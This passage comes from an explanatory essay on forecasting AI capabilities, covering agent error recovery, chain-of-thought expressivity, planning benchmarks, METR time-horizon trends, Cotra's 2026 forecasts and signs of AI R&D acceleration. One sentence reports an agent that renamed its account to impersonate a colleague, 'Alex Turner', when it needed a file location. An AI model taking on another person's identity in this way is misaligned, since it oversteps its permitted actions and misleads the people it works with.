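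| Task length | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a k of 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which a lot of useful work requires, are very uncertain.

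A falling risk might mean that agents recover from mistakes. It could also appear because some tasks are harder per minute than others, which makes average success fall more slowly than a half-life curve even when the risk is constant within each task. Researchers have to look at individual errors to tell the two explanations apart.

### How often agents recover

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs by agents using websites and desktop software and found 1,403 errors. The agents fixed 725 of these without help, usually within two or three steps. One agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later.

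On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, recovered from 65.9% and made fewer errors, about 1.0 per run instead of 1.9. Together, these changes cut unrepaired errors per run by about two thirds. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, LeCun's formula would give success rates of 58% and 71% at these two recovery rates, compared with 37% with no recovery and 90% if the model repaired nine errors in ten.

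Smaller models can be much worse at recovering from their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps, then used RL to train agents to recover more often.

Other evidence suggests that one error makes the next more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. They also cite a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Fixing only some errors wasn't enough in Duan and colleagues' data, where agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they fixed every error, 18% of those on which they fixed some, and 21% of those on which they fixed none.

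Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it shows that the information they needed to recover was often available. In another run they describe, an agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

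Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. If the agent never repairs its errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, about 60% survive. LeCun was right that small error rates matter a great deal over long tasks, but his argument did not establish a limit, because developers can reduce the number of lasting errors through better models, outside checks and training in recovery.

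### What a model can compute in one pass

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer works on the whole input in parallel, so a longer input doesn't give the model more steps to carry out one after another. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups around. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time, but a transformer that has to answer immediately has the same number of layers for 10,000 swaps as for ten.

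*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that answers immediately can't reliably track cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, or work out whether a route connects two points in an arbitrarily large network. This holds even if training finds the best possible parameters.

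The hidden assumption is that the model has to answer immediately. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can read each one back, so it can note the ball's position after every swap and start the next step from there. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that what a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it may write. The results describe how the number of steps has to grow with the length of the input, but an input of 1,000 tokens gives a rough idea:

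| Growth in written steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little more than with no steps |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Follow the cups |
| Quadratic | About 1,000,000 | Find whether a route connects two points in a network |

If the number of written steps can grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. A later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), confirms that written steps make transformers strictly more powerful. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that running the same layers repeatedly also gets around the limit, and that for the route problem the number of repeats only has to grow logarithmically.

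*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) measured how writing out reasoning affects accuracy. On grade-school word problems, the model Qwen-2.5-32B scored 39.9% when answering directly and 93.8% when writing out its reasoning. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, writing out reasoning raised its score only from 82.0% to 84.4%. Accuracy on direct answers fell as problems required more steps, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed about the same.

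The theorem suggested which tasks would benefit from writing, but the theory can't explain the size of this effect, so the researcher had to measure it by experiment. Kurtulush calculates that a related formal limit would guarantee failure in these models only for prompts longer than 10^(10^34) tokens, while the benchmark questions had at most a few thousand.

Models are also getting better at answering without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this ability on 43 benchmarks. According to PulseAugur's *Frontier AI models show rapid growth in internal reasoning capabilities*, GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of just over three minutes without written reasoning, and such horizons had doubled every year for six years. Models can manage hours when they write out their reasoning, so the one-pass limit is still useful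 for forecasting tasks that leave no time for writing, such as reacting to events in a real-time game.

### The claim that language models can't plan

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models can neither make reliable plans nor check them. One of their reasons was that a system that takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". In a footnote, they set aside written-out reasoning because it changes the original prompt or training. That was true, but developers were free to change both.

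Kambhampati and colleagues drew their main evidence from PlanBench, a set of planning problems. In its Blocksworld problems, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but gives the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. Models scored much lower on the mystery version, which Kambhampati and colleagues took as a sign that the models were recalling plans rather than making them.

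*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model. The table adds newer results from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used a smaller sample of problems.

| Model, working alone | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Best score without reasoning training, 2024 | 62.6% | 4.3% |
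| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested on this set | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested on this set | 97.0% |

Despite the jump, there were good reasons for caution in 2024. On 110 larger problems needing at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. It recognised only 27% of impossible problems as impossible, and for most of the rest it produced a plan that couldn't work. It also cost about $42 per 100 problems, while a conventional planner solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each.

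The difficulty with longer plans didn't last. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly written problems, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without using any tools, more than the best conventional planner's 234. It still solved 231 when the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings. It remained much weaker than conventional planners on some kinds of problem, and the test accepted any valid plan, not just the shortest.

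GPT-5.4's 33.3% seems inconsistent with these results. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across four sets of PlanBench problems, while GPT-5.4 averaged 28%. The larger, newer model seems unlikely to be that much worse at planning, so the gap may come from settings such as how long each model reasoned before answering. When GPT-5.4 could translate the problem for a conventional planner and repair its translation, it solved every Mystery Blocksworld problem. A forecast about whether a model "can plan" therefore has to specify which tools it has and how much it may reason.

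Some planning is still difficult. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents that have to find the tools they need in very large collections. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of the tasks, and most other models completed fewer than 60%.

Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that there was no reason to expect useful self-criticism unless developers trained models on "corrections data" as well as correct data. RL lets models practise correcting their own mistakes. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to this sort of training rather than to much more computing power. The Kambhampati paper had identified what training was missing, so a forecaster who asked how hard it would be to provide could have done better than one who remembered only the paper's title.

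### No reward for vague tasks

One unresolved argument, which treats verifier's law as a limit, is that developers can't use RL to teach vague tasks because nobody can score them well. For example, if a model advises a struggling company, the results take years to arrive and depend partly on luck, and experts may disagree about the advice. If another model rates the advice, the first model may only learn to please the rater.

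Optimists reply that training on checkable tasks may improve a model's other skills enough that it needs little further training to advise a company. They add that people learn to run companies without thousands of scored attempts. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index give this reply some support, but the support is limited because the index's projects come with clear briefs.

Experts could test the argument by writing a few hundred vague tasks and keeping them secret from developers. Judges would compare each new model's answers with those of professionals, without knowing which were which. The test would also need checkable tasks that take people as long as the vague ones. If several generations of models improved greatly on the checkable tasks and hardly at all on the vague ones, the argument would look right. If scores on both rose at similar rates, it would look wrong, at least for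 vague tasks of that length.

### No learning on the job

An employee who has spent six months at a company knows which supplier always delivers late and why last year's redesign failed. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it starts each job without this knowledge unless someone includes it in the text it receives. *Agent economics*, a forum post based on Ord's half-life model, argues that agents need a breakthrough in continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience) before they can do much longer tasks reliably. It notes that some people expect the breakthrough to take 5 to 20 years. A later post by the same author, *On economics of A(S)I agents*, adopts the declining failure rate but still treats continual learning as the missing breakthrough.

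A system can learn even when the model's parameters don't change. A scaffold can store notes and past work, and developers can include records of that work in the next round of training. Duan and colleagues found a possible sign of learning within single runs. After recovering from an error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. But some types of error may be easier to fix. Written notes about a skill may also be a poor substitute for practising it.

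A company could test this by giving an agent three months of real work and letting it keep notes without restriction. The company would then give new tasks from the same job to that agent and to a fresh copy without the notes, and compare the difference in their performance with a new employee's improvement over the same period. If the experienced agent did no better than the fresh copy, the missing ability would be a serious obstacle. If it improved about as much as the employee, fixed parameters would matter much less than the argument implies.

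### Limits to scaling RL

Another argument is that RL will soon become too expensive to improve models much further. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. If an attempt takes 30,000 tokens, the model has to generate all of them to get that one score, whereas pretraining scores a prediction on every token. Longer tasks require even more tokens per score. Developers also have to keep writing harder tasks, with tests for each, as models master the old ones.

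However, some information is more useful than other information. Most tokens on a web page teach an advanced model very little, while learning that a long solution worked can reinforce several good decisions at once. Developers can get more out of each attempt by giving partial credit, and they can use models to help write new tasks. The early gains from RL, such as those in o1, also took little compute, though later gains may not.

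AI companies hold most of the evidence that would settle this. They would need to publish how scores on unfamiliar tasks change as the computation spent on RL grows, say, a hundredfold. One series of experiments should keep the practice tasks the same, and another should keep adding new ones. If scores levelled off only in the first series, the limit would be the supply of tasks, which more money might fix. If they levelled off in both, the problem would be with the method.

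### When a limit holds

Some limits do apply to the whole system. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) shows that no model can be more reliable than the available information allows. Suppose the tree-care company will accept only one of three equally likely colours for its logo, and the brief doesn't specify which. A model that has to guess will be right a third of the time, however large it is. If the model can ask the client, it can get the missing information, and the limit no longer applies.

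The compounding-error formula holds when nobody can undo the errors. If an agent makes 1,000 payments, each with an independent 0.1% chance of going irretrievably to the wrong account, it has a 37% chance of getting them all right. Noticing a mistake afterwards doesn't help, so only a check before each payment can lower the error rate. Restoring the agent to an earlier state can make things worse, since Wang and colleagues cite cases in which restored agents repeated payments that had already gone through.

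Waiting can also be unavoidable. More computing power won't shorten a ten-year diet trial, though an AI might predict some of the results from existing data.

In these cases, the argument accounts for everything the system is allowed to do and applies at the scale of the actual task. When an argument doesn't do both, a forecaster can replace "models can't do this" with "models can't do this until someone supplies X", then estimate what X would cost and find out who is working on it. For planning, X was practice at correcting mistakes, which Kambhampati and colleagues pointed to in February 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview that September.

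## Putting dates on the forecast by extending a trend

Knowing what a model lacks and who is working to supply it doesn't tell a forecaster when the model will get it. The training that planning needed arrived within seven months, but no one could have worked out from the argument over planning whether it would take seven months or seven years. To get a date, forecasters measure how fast a score has been rising and calculate when it would cross a given threshold at that pace. The calculation is easy, and most errors come from choosing an unsuitable score or stretch of history, or from assuming that the pace won't change.

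### How to fit and extend a trend

The forecaster starts by choosing a metric. It should measure something close to the question and have room to rise until the date being forecast, and testers should have applied it in the same way to old and new models. A benchmark on which the best model already scores 90% is nearly useless for a forecast two years ahead. An index that combines many benchmarks stays useful longer, because its makers can add harder tests as the old ones saturate. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from dozens of benchmarks. Its points have no everyday meaning, so a forecaster has to go back to the individual benchmarks to find out what a model at 170 can do that a model at 165 can't.

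Forecasters must next choose which period to fit the trend to. They usually include only models that set a record when they came out, since the question is normally about the best AI available. A long period averages out lucky and unlucky measurements, but may include years when developers trained models quite differently. A short period reflects current methods, but two or three unusual models can determine the result. Fithian found that models progress unusually easily from time horizons of 2 minutes to 30 minutes, so a doubling time fitted across that range may be too short for longer horizons.

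The forecaster then transforms the data so that steady progress appears as a straight line. For time horizons this means taking logarithms, which is the same as assuming a constant doubling time d:

T(t) = T₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

Here T₀ is the horizon on the starting date t₀. METR fitted this exponential curve, a straight line, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, to the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also decided against an S-curve because its early part looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

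Percentages do need an S-curve, because they can't pass 100%. The website TakeoverBench, which tracks dangerous capabilities, fits S-curves to scores with a maximum and exponentials to measures without one, and starts each projection from the latest record. An S-curve has the form

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m is the date on which the score reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. If L is 100%, this is the method that extended the odds on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% and 41.3% to 95% in December 2027.

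That calculation assumed that evaluators would eventually accept every project. Suppose instead that they would turn down a fifth of the AI's products however good they were, because some briefs leave a lot to taste. The ceiling is then 80%, and the same two scores give these rough dates:

| Pass rate | Date if the ceiling is 100% | Date if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | December 2026 | December 2026 |
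| 75% | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| 90% | September 2027 | Never |

The ceiling has almost no effect on the date for 50% but a large effect on the date for 90%. Scores in the lower half of the range contain very little information about the ceiling, so the forecaster has to estimate it separately, for instance by checking how often evaluators accept a second professional's version of the same project.

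Software that fits the line also gives a confidence interval, but that interval usually assumes that the trend is straight and that the only error is scatter around it. A backtest is more informative. The forecaster fits the line to all but the last year of data, then checks how far off the line's forecast for that year is.

The last step is to widen the interval for a possible change of slope. Suppose the standard deviation of the current horizon is half a doubling, and that of the future pace is 0.7 doublings a year. If the two errors are independent, the forecast for h years ahead has a standard deviation of

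√(0.5² + (0.7h)²) doublings

After one year, the forecast's margin of error is 0.86 doublings, or a factor of 1.8 in either direction. After three years it is 2.2 doublings, or a factor of about 4.5, and nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about the pace of the trend. Better measurements of today's models would therefore improve the one-year forecast but barely improve the three-year one.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

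In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence how long the longest 50% time horizon reported by METR would be by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and two doublings from about five hours give 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run one. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was about 40, though Cotra expected METR wouldn't be able to measure a horizon that long.

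The choice of period matters enormously here. Opus 4.5 came out about 400 days before the end of 2026, so the formula above gives:

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run average | 18 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 22 hours |
| 135 days | 2025 | 38 hours |

Running the formula backwards gives the doubling times implied by Cotra's percentiles: about 244 days for a horizon of 15 hours, 173 days for 24 hours, and 131 days for 40 hours. The 80th percentile, 40 hours, almost exactly matched the pace of 2025, so the forecast gave only about a one-in-five chance that progress would continue at that pace or faster.

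That caution was defensible because the 2025 figure came from a single year, and a few strong models can make a year look fast. But a forecaster who had written down the doubling times implied by the percentiles might have asked whether a return to a slower pace was four times as likely as a continuation of the 2025 pace, and what would have caused the slowdown.

In March, a little over five weeks after the January forecast, Cotra (2026) called its figures much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In February, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and gave more weight to the results behind it. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the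 time and four reliably. Agents had also done precisely specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that the true horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by then.

Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 at the end of December takes about three doublings, or one every 108 days. That is faster than any pace METR had measured over a full year. Cotra expected the line to steepen because longer jobs are easier to divide. Different people can work on parts of a month-long project at the same time, but two people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug. If a six-month project is a collection of two-week tasks, an agent that handles two-week tasks reliably could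 do the whole project by passing notes to copies of itself. Cotra doubted that this would work fully, since dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

### What METR has measured since

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. By then, the best models were becoming too capable for its task suite to measure well. The next full set of results was the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Faisal, it gave recent models such as GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

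If a working week is 40 hours, the November figure falls at the top of Cotra's January range. Another six weeks at the reported pace would bring it to roughly 50 hours by the end of December, about twice the January median and half the March guess. Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 80th percentile one time in five, so doing so here would not be a serious failure. The March revision was in the right direction but probably too large.

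The March guess used nearly the right pace, so its error most likely came from the starting point. A horizon of 12 hours in early February that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached almost 70 hours by early November. To reach 40 hours, it would have had to start at about 7, which is inside the interval of 5.3 to 66. The tasks in the new suite may also be harder for their length than the old ones, in which case the two figures aren't comparable. This will be difficult to check because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

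*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 re-analysis by the forum user ErnestScribbler, examined how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time is less sensitive because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size would move a forecast date by a little over four months at the latest pace.

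If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the trend line understates how fast recent progress has been. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

Cotra's second trend forecast did better. In January the top score on the ECI was 154 and the index was rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169 for the end of December. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra later scored 166. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. Cotra made both forecasts in the same month with the same method, and one was close while the other was too low, so neither result is much evidence about trend extrapolation in general. Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, which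 Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored in August.

### A horizon on which tasks?

A time-horizon forecast depends on the collection of tasks being measured, and changing the collection can change the result by several orders of magnitude. METR's original suite consists mostly of self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. It also found that models performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

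At the optimistic end, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in early 2026, expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of the year on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon on those tasks to be more like hours or days.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's, which was about nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Critics have objected that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for any model, however advanced. Even so, a factor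 of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. A model that can do a tidy task would take that much longer to manage an untidy one of the same length, provided the untidy horizon grows just as fast. If it grows more slowly, as Naam's comparison suggests, the delay will keep growing.

Some work has no numerical trend to extend. In the November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, and had its staff judge them. None was good enough to use. Faisal reports that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above" it. Nobody can calculate a rate of progress from two verbal grades, and METR has only a few tasks of this kind.

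A forecaster should therefore use the series whose tasks most resemble the one being forecast, even if that series is short and noisy. For the tree-care company's animated advertisement, that is the Remote Labor Index, which includes that project. METR's chart has more data and a trend line that fits better, but its tasks are less like making an advertisement.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

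Researchers have also tried to predict how well a model will do on a given test before anyone builds or tests the model. A developer can do this with a "model ladder", a series of small models trained in the same way as the large one to come. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used a ladder to make predictions in two steps. They first fitted a curve for the loss on the correct answers to one task:

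task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A fitted S-curve then converts task loss into accuracy. This second step is necessary because loss falls smoothly, while accuracy often stays near chance, then climbs, then flattens out.

The ladder took about 1% as much computing power to train as the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points for both models. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, mostly because scores on those tasks fluctuated from one model to the next. This accuracy is impressive, and useful to a developer deciding whether a training run is worth the money. The method is less useful to outsiders, who don't have the ladder. It also covers only pretraining,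 so it wouldn't have predicted the gains from RL in mathematics and code.

Outsiders can extend trends using models that companies have already released. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected benchmark results for about 100 public models and found that a few underlying ability scores accounted for most of the differences between them. Model families varied in how efficiently they turned computing power into these abilities, but the relation between the abilities and performance on a harder task was much the same across families. The researchers could therefore fit that relation on weaker models and extend it to stronger ones. Using this method, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent fairly precisely from simpler non-agent tests.

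Neither method gives dates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) added them by predicting how a model's general rating would rise with its release date, and then predicting benchmark scores from the rating. One of its targets was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where a solution is correct if it passes the project's tests. The paper forecast that by early 2026 an agent with a simple scaffold would solve about 55% of them, and the best agents about 85%. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

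That is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, and slightly better than the median forecast in AI Digest's survey for 2025. The gap between 55% and 85% matters as much as the small error. It comes from the scaffold and the effort people put into getting the most out of a model, so a question about what "AI" would score on the benchmark that didn't specify either would have had two defensible answers 30 points apart.

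ADeLe, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, predicts whether a model will succeed on an individual question. It rates each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and specialised knowledge, with levels running from 0 to 5 and above. It then profiles each model by the level on each scale at which the model succeeds about half the time. A model with a profile of 4 for knowledge and 2.5 for spatial reasoning, for example, is likely to fail a question that demands level 3 in both, because its spatial reasoning is too weak. In the researchers' tests, the demand ratings predicted success better than methods based on the wording of the questions, particularly on kinds of task absent from the predictor's training data.

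An ability profile by itself describes a model that already exists. To forecast with it, someone would have to rate a future task on all 18 scales, extend the trend for each ability, and find the date when the last ability reaches the level the task requires. This would improve on extending an average because tasks with different demands would get different dates, but the forecast would depend on 18 trends, any of which could change.

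### When the test stops working

A test's estimates become unreliable before its scores reach the maximum. If a model passes most of METR's longest tasks, the task length at which the fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate lies beyond the data, and one or two results can change it greatly. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings. Even at the fast pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that is over a year of progress. One such measurement is compatible with progress speeding up, slowing down, or continuing on the old trend.

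Adding harder tasks is slow. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Opus 4.6 came out the following month and made the new suite look nearly saturated as well. Timing people also takes more work as tasks get longer. Having three professionals attempt a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and if two of them give up, the estimate rests on a single completion time.

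Saturation tends to make forecasters underestimate progress. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores flatten, and anyone who fits a line to those scores will conclude that progress is slowing. A forecaster can guard against this by dropping scores close to the ceiling, or by switching to a harder test that was used alongside the old one for long enough to connect the two sets of scores.

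Flaws in a test can also limit scores, but nobody knows where the ceiling is. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which can lower them. Suppose that, for 15% of the problems, the tests reject every correct solution a model could work out for itself. A model that hasn't memorised the expected solutions then can't score above 85%, however good it becomes, while one that has can score higher without being better at programming.

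This makes the forecast of 85% harder to judge. If the real ceiling was near 85%, the forecasters had predicted a nearly perfect score, and the actual 80.9% was also closer to perfect than it looked. They may also have been lucky that the two faults partly cancelled out. Either way, the forecast was only about the benchmark. Someone who used it to decide when AI could take over a company's bug fixes was relying on an assumption that the audit later undermined.

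### When the slope changes

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

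A forecaster extending the line in December 2025 could not have predicted this change from the data. What to forecast next depends on why the slope changed, and there are at least two possible explanations. One is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, in which case the new pace might last or increase. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, prefers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power in a few months. If gw is right, the recent fast progress is catching up on lost time, and it would be more sensible to extend the average rate since 2022, a fall in loss of roughly 0.04 or 0.05 a year, than the recent rate of 0.156.

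Anthropic's figures partly support gw. Its loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thinks part of the contrast may exist because OpenAI's loss was unusually flat before. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

A bend in one series doesn't have to appear in another. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, such as for long reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that large-scale RL had brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. The ECI's steady rise may therefore combine two unsteady processes, with RL providing most of the gains for a while and pretraining contributing more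 in 2026. METR offers its explanation only as a hypothesis, but if it's correct, the ECI's smoothness is partly a coincidence and forecasters shouldn't count on it to continue.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements can be true if AI's help has only offset growing difficulty elsewhere, but outsiders cannot check this.

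At Anthropic, by contrast, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own work on research probably accounted for more than half of the increase, according to the same summary. A milestone that was two years away at the old pace would then be between 8 and 18 months away. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't examine the grounds for the finding. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

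The blogger nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers an explanation for faster progress on the ECI that doesn't assume AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this interpretation, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale RL, and Anthropic began later. The industry's record scores follow whichever company is ahead, so the two doublings haven't made that trend four times as steep. A forecaster who mistakes a change of leader for a general acceleration and multiplies the slope again will predict dates that are too early.

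The opposite mistake is to expect a break from the trend that doesn't come. Before GPT-5, Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that a great expansion of RL would make progress in 2025 exceptionally fast, perhaps with 8-hour horizons by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The mechanism was real, and horizons reached about 12 hours the following February, so the arguments were wrong mainly about timing. This is a good reason to let such arguments widen a forecast's interval but move its centre only a little.

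### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

Even a trend that holds perfectly may be of little use for forecasting a single task. The standard example is BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues introduced in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022). Average performance improved fairly smoothly as models grew, but on some tasks models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved abruptly. Tasks that improved steadily tended to depend on knowledge or memory, while those that improved abruptly often had several steps or a scoring rule that gave no credit for nearly correct answers.

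That year people disagreed about what this meant for forecasting. In the forum post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Alyssa Vance compared how much performance on each task improved from one model size to the next with how much it improved at the following step, and found almost no relation. If the first gain doesn't help predict the second, there is no point in extending a trend line for a single task.

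Noise lowers the correlation in this test because both gains use the middle score. If that score happens to be too high, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. If the three scores differed only by random noise of the same size, the correlation between the gains would be −0.5. A correlation near zero could therefore hide some real persistence, but it is still a weak basis for a forecast.

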